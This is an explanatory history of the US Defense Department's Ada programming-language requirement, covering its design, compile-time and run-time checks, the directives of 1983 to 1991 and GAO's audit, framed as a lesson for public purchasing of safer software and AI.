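# The US Defense Department's Ada requirement and government purchasing as a lever for safer software and AI

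## Background: defense software in the 1970s and how a buyer can dictate design

Ada is a programming language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s, mainly for the software inside weapons. From 1983 the department required its suppliers to write new software in Ada, at first only for systems critical to military missions. It widened this rule, the Ada requirement, in 1987, and Congress made it law from 1991. Many projects ignored the rule, and the department dropped it in 1997. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), an outside review of the policy by the National Research Council, reported that the department owned about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon and command systems. Few commercial programmers had taken up the language by then. The episode raises the question of when a public buyer can get suppliers to build a safer product than they would have built anyway. Governments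 that buy AI systems from commercial suppliers now face the same question.

### Languages, compilers and embedded software

People write instructions for a computer in a programming language. The machine cannot run this text, called source code, directly, so a program called a compiler checks it and translates it into instructions the machine can run. Assembly languages require the programmer to manage the machine's workings in detail. In a high-order language, by contrast, one instruction usually becomes several machine instructions, and a program can move to another make of computer with some changes. This definition comes from *Programming Language* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

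The choice of language affects errors because a compiler can check only what the programmer has written down. Suppose a missile program stores altitude and remaining fuel as plain numbers. In a permissive language, nothing stops a programmer from adding the two by mistake. If the language requires the programmer to declare what kind of quantity each number is and what range it may fall in, the compiler can reject the faulty line before the program runs. These declarations make the code more work to write. In *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (1976), the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre working for the department, described a language without such requirements as "very easy to use, but also very easy to abuse". The institute favoured safety, reasoning that writing code took less than a sixth of the total programming effort and that the department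 had bigger problems with reliability and maintenance.

Declarations also help the people who have to change a program years later, most of whom never met its author. The declarations keep the original programmer's knowledge of the data in the program text, where both the compiler and the maintainer can read it.

There are limits to this, because a compiler cannot detect that the programmer has misunderstood what the pilot needs. The National Research Council concluded that the programming language mattered less than a sound grasp of the requirements, a mature development process and a good overall design. It cited a cost model in which a 300,000-line program developed with a bad process often cost more than twice as much as one developed with a good process, and had more than five times the rate of delivered defects.

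Embedded software is software inside a larger machine, such as an aircraft, a ship or a missile. In the 1970s these programs often had 50,000 to 100,000 lines and stayed in service for 10 to 15 years. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that a year's revisions could equal the original program in size. Writing the first version was therefore a small part of the work, so the argument for a common language relied heavily on life-cycle cost, which is the cost of building software plus the cost of maintaining and changing it until it is retired.

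### A cost problem that nobody could measure well

In the early 1970s, software had a poor reputation in the Pentagon because it came late, it failed, and its cost was hard to predict. Delays alone could be expensive. The institute described a command and control system, worth about $1.4 billion and meant to last seven years, that entered service six months late because its software was not ready. The lost six months were worth roughly $100 million. GAO's *Managing Weapon System Software* (1978) put spending on weapon software at more than $3 billion a year and rising, and blamed technical and management problems for software that was often unreliable. GAO also said that managers gave software less attention than hardware.

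The National Research Council later illustrated the crisis by noting that the cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51 percent between 1968 and 1973, even as hardware became much cheaper. That figure, from the institute's 1976 paper, is a poor guide to the software in weapons. It combines hardware with software and covers only the computers that the department reported under the Brooks Act, a 1965 law on federal computing. Most embedded computers fell outside that reporting. The figure also fits poorly with a 1974 paper by the same author, David Fisher, that compared the same two years. *DOD Weapon Systems Software Acquisition and Management Study* (Asch, Kelliher and colleagues, 1975) summarized his finding that total reported costs had not changed, while cost per system had risen 4 or 5 percent and spending on outside contractors had risen 54 percent. Part of any real increase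 may have paid for systems that did more.

Estimates of total software spending are somewhat firmer than estimates of its growth. Fisher estimated that in 1973 all defense software cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year, with more than half going to embedded systems. He had to work out the weapons share by analogy with private industry because no accounts recorded it. Asch and colleagues at MITRE, a research contractor, asked the offices in charge of 14 weapon systems for detailed software costs and generally did not get them. The department therefore set out to fix a cost problem without a baseline, which later made it hard to tell whether Ada had helped.

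The number of languages is just as uncertain, and nobody ever made a full count. GAO wrote that defense systems in 1974 used over 300 languages or versions of languages. In 1976 the institute estimated at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects, a figure widely repeated since, but remarked that nobody knew whether the true number was 500 or 1,500. The variety was greatest in embedded software. Offices that handled payrolls and stores had mostly settled on COBOL, and scientists on FORTRAN, while weapon projects kept inventing their own languages or used assembly language.

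Writing defense software in project-specific languages tied each system to the company that first built it. A contractor would design a language for one project at government expense and then be the only firm that used or understood it. Often the contractor had written the compiler and other tools in another language that it owned. When the system needed changes, the department could hardly take the work elsewhere. The Institute for Defense Analyses called such a language "a handy device to assure a continued flow of business to the contractor". Having so many languages also kept the tools primitive, because each project had to build its own compiler and debugging aids without the time or money to build good ones.

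### How the department buys

The department buys a weapon through a contract that states what the supplier must deliver, by when and for how much. A contract can describe what the product must do and leave the design to the supplier. It can also include a purchasing requirement, which is a condition on how the supplier designs or produces the product. The Ada requirement was a condition on production, so a radar program that worked perfectly would still break the rule if its programmers had written it in another language.

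Dictating design has known drawbacks, and the department was arguing about them when Ada arrived. One proposal would have made the armed services use computer hardware built to government-owned designs. In *DOD Should Change Its Approach To Reducing Computer Software Proliferation* (1983), GAO objected that such a rule would shut out much of the computer industry, cut the services off from new technology and spend public money on work that private firms were already doing. GAO wanted the services to state their needs and let companies compete to meet them. Yet it also urged the department to standardize on Ada. It reasoned that software had overtaken hardware as the main cost of a computer system over its life, and that a common language would still leave suppliers free to offer any machine able to run it.

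A program manager is the official responsible for delivering one defense system on time and within budget. At set points, senior officials hold a milestone review to decide whether the project may go on to the next phase. These reviews suited software badly because they followed the pattern of hardware, where spending is heaviest during mass production, while spending on software is heaviest before development is complete. Asch and colleagues also estimated that 40 percent or more of the money for weapon software never passed through the department's formal review council.

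The department can grant a project a waiver, which is official permission to depart from a purchasing requirement. Under the Ada requirement, requests for waivers to use another language went to very senior offices, which handled them separately from the milestone reviews that decided whether a project could proceed. Few projects ever asked for a waiver.

The last route is to buy a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) product, one already sold on the open market, and use it unchanged. Such products needed neither Ada nor a waiver. They are available immediately and their makers improve them often, but the National Research Council warned that the buyer has no control over the upgrades and that the products' reliability is "often unknown or inadequate".

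Program managers had little reason to care about maintenance. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *DOD Weapon Systems Software Management Study* (1975) quoted an explanation from an Institute for Defense Analyses team that had studied the cost of military electronics in general. According to the team, support costs fell in future years, and managers neither accounted for them nor paid them out of current funds. Managers therefore tried to hold down development and production costs, "even though lifetime support costs may dominate".

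Suppose a shared language adds $2 million to the cost of developing a system, then saves $1 million a year in maintenance for 12 years. The department comes out $10 million ahead, ignoring interest. But the program manager, who will probably have moved on before the savings arrive, sees a budget overrun of $2 million and perhaps a late delivery. The example is plausible, because the institute itself conceded that adopting an existing language was often riskier for a new project than inventing one, at least during development. The supplier also stood to lose its hold on the maintenance work.

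The electronics team wanted to deal with this split by making one party responsible for both the purchase price and the cost of support, so that whoever saved money early would also pay for it later. The Defense Department's Ada requirement was instead an order from above that left the manager's budget and deadlines unchanged. The National Research Council later faulted the policy for this, saying it lacked positive incentives.

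### What a purchasing requirement can achieve

A purchasing requirement may have three quite different effects, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

A condition on design can make the goods the buyer receives safer. The buyer needs only enough money to make the contract worth having and enough skill to check that the supplier has complied. But the condition is a stand-in for the quality the buyer wants. GAO pointed out in 1989 that people can write bad programs in Ada, as in any other language.

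A government buyer can also change the product that everyone else buys, if the supplier finds it cheaper to sell one version than to keep a special one for the government. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, adopted the language CORAL-66 in 1970 and required a tested and approved compiler for it on every computer used in a weapon system. The Institute for Defense Analyses reported that CORAL-66 then became widely accepted in commercial work too. This effect depends on the buyer's share of the market, and American officers saw theirs shrinking. In 1972, eleven years before the Ada requirement took effect, an Air Force study summarized by Asch and colleagues warned that the service was losing its influence over computing as the industry turned to commercial customers, and that unless it acted soon, it would end up adapting machines designed for banks, insurance companies and welfare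 agencies.

Finally, a requirement can create tools and skills that the market would not have paid for. No single weapon project could justify the cost of a first-rate compiler, but hundreds of projects sharing one language could, and suppliers could sell their tools to all of them. The institute calculated that even $10 million a year for the common language would be much less than one percent of the department's software spending.

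The hoped-for returns were large, but the evidence for them was thin. In one experiment, MIT researchers used tools they had built earlier to write a program that could read hand-sent Morse code through noise. They produced between 139 and 909 instructions per person per day, depending on what one counts, compared with a rule of thumb of ten. The institute thought 491 was the fairest figure. However, no second team did the same job for comparison, and the researchers knew their tools much better than ordinary contractors would.

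The Department of Defense first sought a common language to cut costs and reduce the number of languages it used. The program began in 1975 to find a single language for embedded systems, according to the department's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978). In *DoD's Common Programming Language Effort*, Fisher (1978) wrote that the program was meant to improve software and make it cheaper to develop and maintain. By 1983 GAO was citing forecasts that one standard language would save $24 billion over 16 years. Fisher had been more cautious in 1976, writing that cheaper software might lead the department to buy more of it, so total spending could rise.

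Reliability was also a motive from the start. Fisher's 1976 paper listed it among the most pressing software problems and noted that errors in military systems can have catastrophic consequences. The department expected the checks that caught errors to reduce maintenance costs as well, so that Ada would cost more for a few years but less over the life of a system. Ada is therefore only partly an example of a buyer choosing a safer but more expensive product. It did impose a safety cost, meaning what a supplier loses in money, speed, capability or sales by choosing a safer design, but the department expected to recover that cost. A buyer who wants a design that stays more expensive for its whole life has a harder task, because no later savings offset the loss.

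## 1975 to 1983: designing Ada and what its checks prevent

In January 1975 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering asked the armed services to begin a joint program for a common language. They formed the High Order Language Working Group, with members from each service, the Defense Communications Agency and NASA. Colonel William Whitaker of the Air Force chaired it, and David Fisher of the Institute for Defense Analyses was its technical adviser. The language was then known only as "DoD-1", according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Whitaker by SIGAda, a society of Ada specialists.

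### From Strawman to Steelman

The group wrote down what the language had to do before it looked for one. Its requirements documents were named after increasingly hard materials: Strawman (April 1975), Woodenman (August 1975), Tinman (January 1976), Ironman (January 1977, revised that July) and Steelman (June 1978). The services sent an early draft to their own offices and to contractors, and asked them for requirements. Fisher's institute then had to turn the many replies into one consistent list, and the group repeated the process.

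Strawman may have been written with deliberate flaws to draw corrections from experts. Wheeler's *Steelman On-Line*, a history published alongside the requirements, quotes the computer scientist Arthur Evans, who had told the group that the draft contradicted itself and was far too ambitious. Evans later learned that these flaws were intentional, because experts who would never have answered a polite request for help were happy to explain how badly the department had misunderstood the problem.

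In Ironman, the Department of Defense (1977) wanted a language that avoided error-prone features, let the compiler find as many mistakes as possible, and put ease of reading above ease of writing. The compiler had to be able to work out the type of every variable before the program ran. Programmers had to state a range for every whole-number variable. If a result was too big for the machine to hold, the program had to treat this as an error rather than silently drop the leading digits.

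Ironman used "shall" for firm requirements and "should" for goals that no objective test could settle. Strong typing and most of the other safety features were "shall" requirements, while simplicity and small size were only "should" goals. Ironman forbade features that its requirements didn't call for, but they called for a great deal. A design team could therefore lose marks for leaving something out, but it would have been hard to prove that a design was too big. This wording was one cause of the later quarrel over Ada's size.

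The group also compared existing languages with the draft requirements. None satisfied them all, but the department concluded that someone could build a language that did.

### Four designs, then two, then one

In 1977 the department hired four contractors to produce competing designs. Each design had a colour as its code name so that reviewers would not know who had produced it. Green came from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull, Red from Intermetrics, Blue from SofTech and Yellow from SRI International. After wide public review, the department kept Red and Green in April 1978. Two months later it issued Steelman, the final requirements, which drew on what the first round of designs had shown to be possible.

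The two finalists' designs went out for public comment in 1979. In May the department chose Green and named it Ada, after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician whom many regard as the first programmer. Reviewers in fifteen countries sent about 900 reports on the language during this phase. The department approved Ada as a military standard on 10 December 1980, Lovelace's birthday, and numbered it 1815 after the year of her birth. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves voluntary standards for American industry, approved a revised version, known as Ada 83, in 1983 after a consultation that brought thousands more comments.

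Ichbiah was proud of this sequence. In a 1984 interview, quoted in the forum thread *ACM interview of Ichbiah in 1984*, he called Ada the first case in the history of programming languages of "things being done in the right order". Few languages have received so much criticism before release, but the reviewers were mostly judging a design on paper. The department fixed the standard before good compilers existed, and so before anyone had written and maintained a large weapons software system in Ada.

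### Why the department forbade dialects

Compilers for the same language can differ even when the language has a written standard. One maker may leave out a feature that is hard to implement, producing a subset of the language, while another may add a convenient feature of its own, producing a superset. A program that uses the added feature works only with that company's compiler, so the buyer is again tied to one supplier. The armed services had reason to worry about this because, as the National Research Council recounted, each already had its own languages and planned to develop them separately.

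The department therefore ruled that Ada would have no subsets or supersets. In 1980 it set up the Ada Joint Program Office, whose duties included keeping the language a single consistent standard. The department also held a trademark on the name, which it could use to stop a company from selling a dialect as Ada.

To enforce the rule, the department required compilers to pass a large set of test programs, the Ada Compiler Validation Capability. Some tests were correct programs that checked their own results, and the compiler had to translate them so that they ran properly. Others contained deliberate errors, and a compiler failed if it accepted one, because it was either skipping a check that the standard required or allowing an extension to the language. New York University's Ada/Ed was the first compiler to pass, on 11 April 1983, though it was more useful for teaching and research than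 for building weapons.

The tests checked whether a compiler followed the standard, so a compiler could pass and still produce slow, bulky programs. Companies put much of their early effort into passing. Wheeler considers the ban on subsets "a terrible mistake" and thinks early Ada would have done much better with an official subset that left out tasks, the feature for running several activities at once. Compilers for such a subset would have been cheaper and would have suited the small computers of the day. However, the department told GAO in the late 1980s that no other language was as well standardized across so many computers, and that standardization was a large part of what it had wanted from Ada.

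### How the checks work

Ada checks for errors both when a program is compiled and while it runs. The compiler checks every line, including lines that testers never reach, and rejects the errors it can detect in the source code. Other errors depend on values that nobody knows in advance, such as a sensor reading, so the compiler inserts instructions that test those values while the program runs. These tests catch an error only when the faulty line runs, which may be in a laboratory or in flight.

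Both depend on declarations. A type is a kind of value together with the operations allowed on it, and Ada programmers can define new ones. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Declarations and Types*, a chapter of the language manual, lists about a dozen kinds of things that a program declares, including variables, types, exceptions, packages and tasks. The following fragment declares two types, one for heights in feet and one for heights in metres, and contains three attempts to add 500 metres to an altitude of 59,000 feet.

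```ada
declare
   type Feet   is range 0 .. 60_000;
   type Metres is range 0 .. 18_000;

   Altitude : Feet   := 59_000;
   Climb    : Metres := 500;

   function To_Feet (M : Metres) return Feet is
   begin
      return Feet (Float (M) * 3.28084);
   end To_Feet;
begin
   Altitude := Altitude + Climb;             -- A
   Altitude := Altitude + Feet (Climb);      -- B
   Altitude := Altitude + To_Feet (Climb);   -- C
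end;
```

The compiler rejects line A. Both variables hold whole numbers, but they have different types, and Ada has no addition that takes one of each. This follows from strong typing and from Ironman's rule that the language must never convert one type into another unless the programmer asks for it.

In line B the programmer explicitly requests a type conversion, so the compiler accepts the line. But `Feet (Climb)` changes only the type, not the number, so 500 metres becomes 500 feet and the new altitude, 59,500 feet, is 1,140 feet too low. Ada has no built-in conversion between metres and feet. It forces the programmer to notice that the two quantities differ, but the programmer must still convert them correctly.

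Line C uses a function to convert 500 metres to 1,640 feet, and the compiler accepts it. If the altitude is still 59,000 feet when the line runs, the sum is 60,640, which is outside the range declared for `Feet`. The program then raises an error called `CONSTRAINT_ERROR` at that line instead of storing the number.

Under the 1983 rules, the compiler doesn't have to catch every range error that is plain from the text. A line that sets `Altitude` to 70,000 is legal. Many compilers would warn about it, but the error occurs only when the program runs.

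C, a language from Bell Laboratories that was spreading quickly in the early 1980s, treats the same job very differently:

```c
typedef long feet;
typedef long metres;

feet   altitude = 59000;
metres climb    = 500;

altitude = altitude + climb;
```

This compiles without errors or warnings and gives 59,500. In C, `typedef` only creates another name for an existing type, so the compiler treats `feet` and `metres` as the same type. Neither has a declared range, so the program would also accept an altitude of 70,000 or minus 5. If the programmer had used `int` instead of `long` on one of the many machines with a 16-bit `int`, the starting altitude of 59,000 would usually have become minus 6,536. A C programmer could write range tests by hand, but would have to remember to add them everywhere the value changed.

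Array bounds checks apply the same idea to lists. If a program keeps the last ten radar contacts in an array numbered 1 to 10 and then tries to use element 11, Ada raises `CONSTRAINT_ERROR`. A C program would normally read or overwrite whatever is stored next to the array in memory, and the damage might appear much later in an unrelated part of the program.

Large programs need checks between their parts as well as inside them. Ada divides a program into packages, each with a specification and a body. The specification lists what other parts of the program may use, such as a function that takes a `Metres` value and returns a `Feet` value. The body contains the working code, which other parts cannot reach. Teams at two companies can agree on the specification and compile it before either has written a body, and the compiler then checks every use against it. C compilers of the time did not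 check calls between separately compiled files, so a call with the wrong number of arguments could compile without an error. A separate tool, lint, found some of these mistakes if programmers ran it.

When a run-time check fails, Ada raises an exception. Normal execution stops at the faulty line and jumps to a handler, which is code the programmer has written for that kind of error. In the altitude example, the handler might keep the last good value and show the pilot a warning. If there is no handler nearby, the exception passes to the part of the program that called this one, and so on upwards. If no level has a handler, that part of the program stops. Checks therefore make silent errors visible, but stopping is not always safer than carrying on with a slightly wrong number, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 would show.

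A weapon's software often has to do several things at once. In a missile, it may have to read sensors, steer and receive commands, all within fractions of a second. Ada lets the programmer write each activity as a task. When two tasks need to exchange data, one calls the other and waits until the other is ready. After the exchange, both continue independently. The compiler checks that the data have the right types, but it can't in general determine whether two tasks will wait for each other forever or change a shared variable at the same moment.

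| Mistake | Ada 83 | Typical C of the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Adding metres to feet | Compiler rejects it | Compiles and gives a wrong number |
| Value outside its intended range | Exception when the line runs | Stores the value, or a corrupted one |
| Reading past the end of an array | Exception when the line runs | Reads neighbouring memory |
| Wrong number of arguments in a call to another file | Compiler rejects it | Often compiles and then misbehaves |
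| Two activities waiting for each other forever | Usually not caught | Usually not caught |
| Correct types but the wrong formula | Not caught | Not caught |

### What the features cost

Checks at compilation do not slow the finished program, but run-time checks do. Before storing a new altitude, for example, the program must compare it with the lower and upper limits. Each comparison takes a little time and a few bytes of memory, and the computers in weapons were short of both. A good compiler can drop checks it can prove unnecessary, such as those on an array index in a loop that runs from the array's first element to its last.

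Programmers can also tell the compiler to leave out checks, using the `SUPPRESS` instruction. The program then runs faster, but a bad array index can corrupt memory much as it would in C. Because the Ada requirement governed the choice of language, a contractor could write every line in Ada, comply fully and still deliver software without Ada's run-time checks. Finding out which checks were still active in the delivered software took closer inspection.

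The British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare thought nobody should switch off such checks. In the 1960s he designed a compiler for the manufacturer Elliott Brothers that checked every array index. Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to remove the checks for speed. They all said no, because they knew how often array-index errors turned up in programs in daily use.

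Ada's design placed the largest burden on compiler makers. Most languages leave multitasking, timekeeping and the handling of hardware signals to the operating system, the software that manages the machine. Ada includes them in the language because many weapon computers had no operating system. A company selling an Ada compiler therefore had to supply much of an operating system for every type of computer, and because subsets were banned, it could not start with the easy parts. The National Research Council noted that C compilers were much easier to build and could expect higher sales. The first production-quality Ada compilers were years late, and the delay shaped much of the Ada requirement's early history.

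### Hoare's warning and the designers' reply

Hoare, who had advised the project since 1975, became Ada's most prominent critic. In October 1980, six weeks before the department approved the military standard, he attacked the language in his lecture for the Turing Award, the highest technical honour in computing. In the lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980), he said that the project had begun with the right goals, among them reliability and simplicity, but had sacrificed them to make the language more powerful. He thought many of Ada's features were unnecessary and some, such as exceptions, were dangerous.

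He argued that reliability depends on simplicity, though he did not object to declarations or checking. In his view, no one can write a wholly reliable compiler for a very complex language, or be sure of one part of a program if its correctness depends on every other part having avoided the language's traps. He wanted the department to cut Ada down to a small, safe core, and he found the ban on subsets absurd: "If you want a language with no subsets, you must make it small." He urged his audience to keep Ada out of nuclear power stations, cruise missiles and early warning systems until this was done.

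Hardly any Ada programs existed for Hoare to judge, so he reasoned from ALGOL 68 and PL/I, two earlier languages whose design committees he had watched closely. The designers of PL/I had made some seven thousand corrections to its description by the time they proposed it as a standard in 1968. This was good evidence that big languages are hard to define and implement, but weaker evidence that Ada programs would fail more often than programs in the languages Ada was to replace, which included assembly language and hundreds of one-off languages. Hoare compared Ada with a smaller Ada, while most weapon projects were choosing between Ada and what they already used.

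The design team was divided. Henry Ledgard, one of its members, and a colleague took up the idea of a subset. Another member, Brian Wichmann, answered the critics in an article of February 1984. He argued that the department had ordered one language for a very wide range of work, that such a language was bound to be large, and that removing exceptions or tasks would violate the requirements. He agreed that a few minor features could go, but calculated that making every change he considered possible would shrink the compiler by only about 20 percent. He added that anyone who wanted a smaller Ada could leave the other features unused.

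Wichmann's best point is his 20 percent figure, which suggests that most of Ada's bulk came from the department's requirements and only a little from the designers' taste. His advice to ignore unwanted features is less convincing, because compiler makers still have to build them all and maintenance programmers have to read whatever the original author used. Hoare was worried about the complexity that comes from the way features interact. Wichmann's count of reserved words (words with a fixed meaning in the language), 62 in Ada and 260 in COBOL, is a poor measure of that complexity.

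Hoare later softened his tone. In 1987 he wrote a foreword to an Ada textbook that Wichmann had co-written. Rogers (2002), an Ada consultant, transcribed the foreword in an online discussion of the lecture. In it, Hoare praised the language's "excellent structural features" and looked forward to better programming practice, but he still blamed the combination of so many complex features for the late arrival of good compilers. Some readers have taken the foreword as a retraction, but it doesn't address his earlier warning about nuclear weapons and power stations, and a foreword to a colleague's book would be an unlikely place to do so.

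His proposal for a small core still had a practical result. Amey (2002), of the British software company Praxis, recalled that the lecture influenced the decision to create SPARK, a restricted form of Ada for software that must not fail. The ban on subsets did not prevent this because it applied to compilers, and programmers could use as little of the language as they liked. A SPARK program is also an Ada program, so an ordinary Ada compiler can translate it.

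## 1983 to 1991: from a memorandum to an act of Congress

Four months after Ada's American standard became final, the Defense Department ordered the armed services to use the language for new mission-critical software. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, issued the order in a memorandum on 10 June 1983. Over the next eight years the requirement expanded to cover nearly all defense software.

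| | 1983 memorandum | 1987 directives | 1991 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | New mission-critical systems | Weapons, intelligence, and command and control; all other software unless another approved language cost less over its life | All department software, "where cost effective" |
| Main exceptions | Systems already committed to another approved language; unmodified commercial products | Systems already in full-scale development; unmodified commercial products | Special exemptions |
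| Who could excuse a project | The service, but a central board could overrule it | The service or agency | An official designated by the Secretary of Defense |
| Legal force | An order to apply a draft policy | Standing orders of the department | Statute |

### An order to apply a draft

DeLauer told the services to apply the Department of Defense's draft *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983) immediately. From 1 January 1984, the policy required Ada in programs entering advanced development, the phase in which a project builds and tests prototypes. From 1 July 1984, it also required Ada in programs entering full-scale engineering development, when contractors design the version that will go into production. The policy did not cover payroll or other office systems.

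Under the draft, a service could grant a waiver only for a specific system or subsystem, and only after weighing the benefit against the cost of increasing the number of languages in use. It then had to send a summary of its reasoning to a central body, the Defense Computer Resources Board, which had 30 days to reverse the decision.

The department never issued the draft as a final instruction, so for almost four years the Ada requirement rested on DeLauer's memorandum. The Department of Defense said the policy applied "consistent with approved introduction plans", which the services wrote themselves, so they had some say over the pace. The Army and the Air Force adopted procedures for major programs in January 1984, while the Navy left out the computers it used most. One member of an online Ada forum, ded (1983), guessed in *Ada in six months????* that the department had announced the policy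 only to test reactions, and thought it unlikely to take effect on time. According to Babiak (1989), in *Ada, The New DoD Weapon System Computer Language*, DeLauer's successor reaffirmed the order in December 1985 and the Secretary of Defense did so in November 1986, which suggests that the services had not treated the matter as settled.

### Compilers arrived after the rule

Few Ada compilers existed in June 1983. That month, one made by the ROLM corporation for its own and Data General's computers passed the department's validation tests. In *Ada Compiler Status and Assoc'd DoD Policy*, Rowley (1983) relayed the news that it was the first of "production quality". Governments, companies and universities had more than forty other compiler projects under way. The National Research Council later described the early products as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive" and said that they delayed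 contractors' move to Ada and discouraged some of the first users.

By the late 1980s, validating an Ada compiler involved more than 3,000 tests, but they did not measure performance, so validation gave program managers little help in choosing among compilers. The Ada Joint Program Office started work on an official set of performance tests in 1983, but the first version came out only in 1988. Until then, managers had to rely on incomplete tests from industry and professional societies or write their own.

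Supply improved quickly after 1985. Early in 1988 GAO surveyed 16 companies that sold three-quarters of the validated compilers and found that nearly all the basic programming tools were on the market. Four of the five outside experts who gave GAO their views on compiler supply thought it was no longer a major problem, except on the Navy's own computers.

The Navy ran its ships and aircraft on custom-built computers that nobody else could buy, so commercial compiler makers had no reason to support them. No Ada tools were available for these computers until about November 1988, when compilers for two of them were going through validation. The Navy therefore could not have complied on its main computers for almost five years after the rule took effect, and it didn't make its program managers ask for waivers. From 1985 it did require Ada, or a waiver, on computers it bought commercially.

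### The services' own tool projects

All three services had tried to build the missing tools themselves. The Army began its Ada Language System in 1980 and planned to use it with a new family of standard battlefield computers. It cancelled the computers in 1984 and had ended the tool project by 1986, after spending about $32.6 million on more than 70 tools. It then released the tools to the public, hoping industry would build on them.

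The Navy adapted the Army's system for three of its standard computers. GAO put the expected cost at about $79.7 million. The department replied that the Navy had spent $46.5 million so far, and that about $15 million of GAO's figure was for improvements planned for 1991 to 1994. A funding cut in 1987 delayed completion by a year, to September 1990.

The Air Force set out in 1979 to produce a compiler and a full set of tools. Costs rose and the schedule slipped, so in 1985 it cut the project to the compiler alone, which it finished in 1987 for about $11.8 million.

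The Army and Navy projects, by far the most expensive, were meant for computers that only the military would use. A common language was supposed to free the department from one-off tools, but it still needed them for these military-only computers.

Commercial suppliers did better. They supplied most of the compilers that appeared after 1985, for a language with few civilian users. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the department had set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984, told GAO that private money had paid for every Ada compiler except the Navy's, but GAO's list of projects includes several that the Air Force paid for. The commercial compilers are still good evidence that a purchasing requirement can get tools built. The memorandum can't have been the only cause, because the forty-odd compiler projects of 1983 had begun before the rule took effect, though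 many of their sponsors were probably counting on defense sales.

Even with more compilers on sale, Ada was hard to use for the most time-critical weapon software. In the Army's Cameo Bluejay project, helicopter computers had to detect, track and jam enemy weapons, and respond to a new situation in less than four milliseconds. For some programs of this kind, the supporting software that came with Ada compilers was too big and switched between tasks too slowly. Ada also lacked a good way to run tasks repeatedly on a fixed schedule.

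Six of the seven experts who discussed the problem with GAO agreed that it was real. Four of the six expected better compilers to solve it, and two thought that Ada's tasks would never be fast enough. The Software Engineering Institute blamed immature compilers and denied that the language was deficient. The department conceded that the language itself caused some of the problems, but cited the Hellfire missile, which was still in development, as a sign that Ada could work under tight limits.

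Engineers could work around the problem by writing the most time-critical parts in assembly language. Of the 100 Ada projects that GAO studied, 59 also used another language, and 44 of those used assembly. The department objected, reasonably, that GAO had not checked how often projects in other languages did the same.

### The 1987 directives

In spring 1987 Deputy Secretary William Taft signed two directives that finally replaced the draft. A directive is a standing order to the department's own offices, and it applies to a contractor only when a program manager writes its terms into a contract.

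The Department of Defense's Directive 3405.2, *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 30 March 1987. It required Ada in every computer integral to a weapon system, and in the simulators, maintenance equipment and research computers that supported the weapon. Systems already in full-scale development could keep their existing language until a major upgrade, which the directive defined as redesigning or adding more than a third of the software.

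Directive 3405.1, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), followed on 2 April and covered all of the department's software. Ada became the single language for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. Offices also had to use it for everything else unless another approved language would be more cost-effective over the life of the system. The approved list included COBOL, FORTRAN, Pascal and several languages that the services had developed, but not C, so new software in C needed a waiver. According to *Second DoD Directive* (1987), an announcement to Ada users, the Comptroller's office prepared this directive. That may explain why it relied on life-cycle cost, while the weapons directive required Ada outright.

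The same directive ranked the department's preferences, subject to an analysis of life-cycle cost. The first choice was commercial off-the-shelf products, which needed no waiver as long as the department did not modify or maintain them. If the department had to have software written, it preferred Ada, then other approved languages.

Although the directives covered much more software than the 1983 draft, they weakened central control over waivers. Each service or agency now decided whether to grant its own. The draft had given a central body the power to reverse a waiver within 30 days, but the directives did not. Each service or agency had to prepare a risk analysis and a full life-cycle cost analysis for every waiver, and senior Pentagon officials could ask to see them. Each service also had to appoint one official to promote Ada and another to handle waivers.

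The department again required Ada before the tools were ready when it extended the rule to office systems. Most such systems keep their records in a database, and programs usually retrieve them with SQL, a standard query language. In 1987 Ada had no standard way to work with SQL. GAO described four proposed methods and found unresolved problems in each. One method, Ada/SQL, let programmers write queries in Ada. But `select`, the basic SQL command for retrieving data, already had another meaning in Ada, so the designers spelled it `selec`. The result was no longer standard SQL, and none of the existing SQL tools worked with it. The Software Engineering Institute began work on a common solution in March 1988, almost a year after the directive took effect.

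### GAO's audit of 1989

In June 1987 the chairman of the House subcommittee on defense spending asked GAO to examine Ada. He worried that the department was relying more and more on a language with little record of performance. GAO intended to study every Ada project in the department, but nobody had a full list. The department and the services identified 123 projects in October 1987, and they found another 75 in the following months. GAO gave up on a complete count and studied 100 projects.

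The Ada Joint Program Office kept a list, but reporting was voluntary and program managers gained nothing by taking part. GAO wanted complete records so that projects could share code and experience. The department agreed in principle, but warned that a detailed list would be expensive to keep up to date and might not be worth it.

Only 13 of the 100 projects had finished. Most of these had produced studies or programming tools, and the others had produced two trainers, a simulator, a manufacturing system and a technology demonstration. Five years after the rule took effect, the sample contained no completed weapon or command system written in Ada, partly because weapon projects take so long. GAO therefore had almost no evidence from which to judge maintenance costs.

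GAO could not work out what the Ada requirement had cost either. Seventy-seven of the projects were developing software for operational use, and their combined budgets exceeded $74 billion, but that figure included aircraft and other hardware, and nobody had separated out the cost of using Ada. GAO could identify only two groups of expenses:

- About $201 million for three organizations from 1982 to 1988. The Ada Joint Program Office received $59.7 million, the Software Engineering Institute $48 million, and STARS, a program to improve software methods and encourage reuse, $93.5 million.
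- About $190 million for 23 projects that studied Ada, demonstrated it or built tools for it. Tools took about $139 million of this.

The department and the institute both objected to these figures. The Ada office and STARS had paid for some of the services' projects, so the two totals overlapped, though the department couldn't say by how much. Air Force records attributed only about 10 percent of the institute's budget to Ada, and counting only that share would reduce the $201 million to about $158 million. GAO kept the full amount because the department expected its savings to come from Ada and better software methods together, and the institute worked on both. The objections are sound if one reads the totals as the price of Ada, but GAO had labelled the $201 million as the cost of the organizations. Neither total included what contractors spent on compilers and training, which they could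 pass on to the department in their prices.

GAO's most serious finding was that the department had no project designed to measure whether Ada saved money over the long term. Department policy required managers to calculate the cost of using Ada only when they wanted to justify another language. The Under Secretary of the Army had complained in December 1987 that he had not yet seen convincing evidence of savings.

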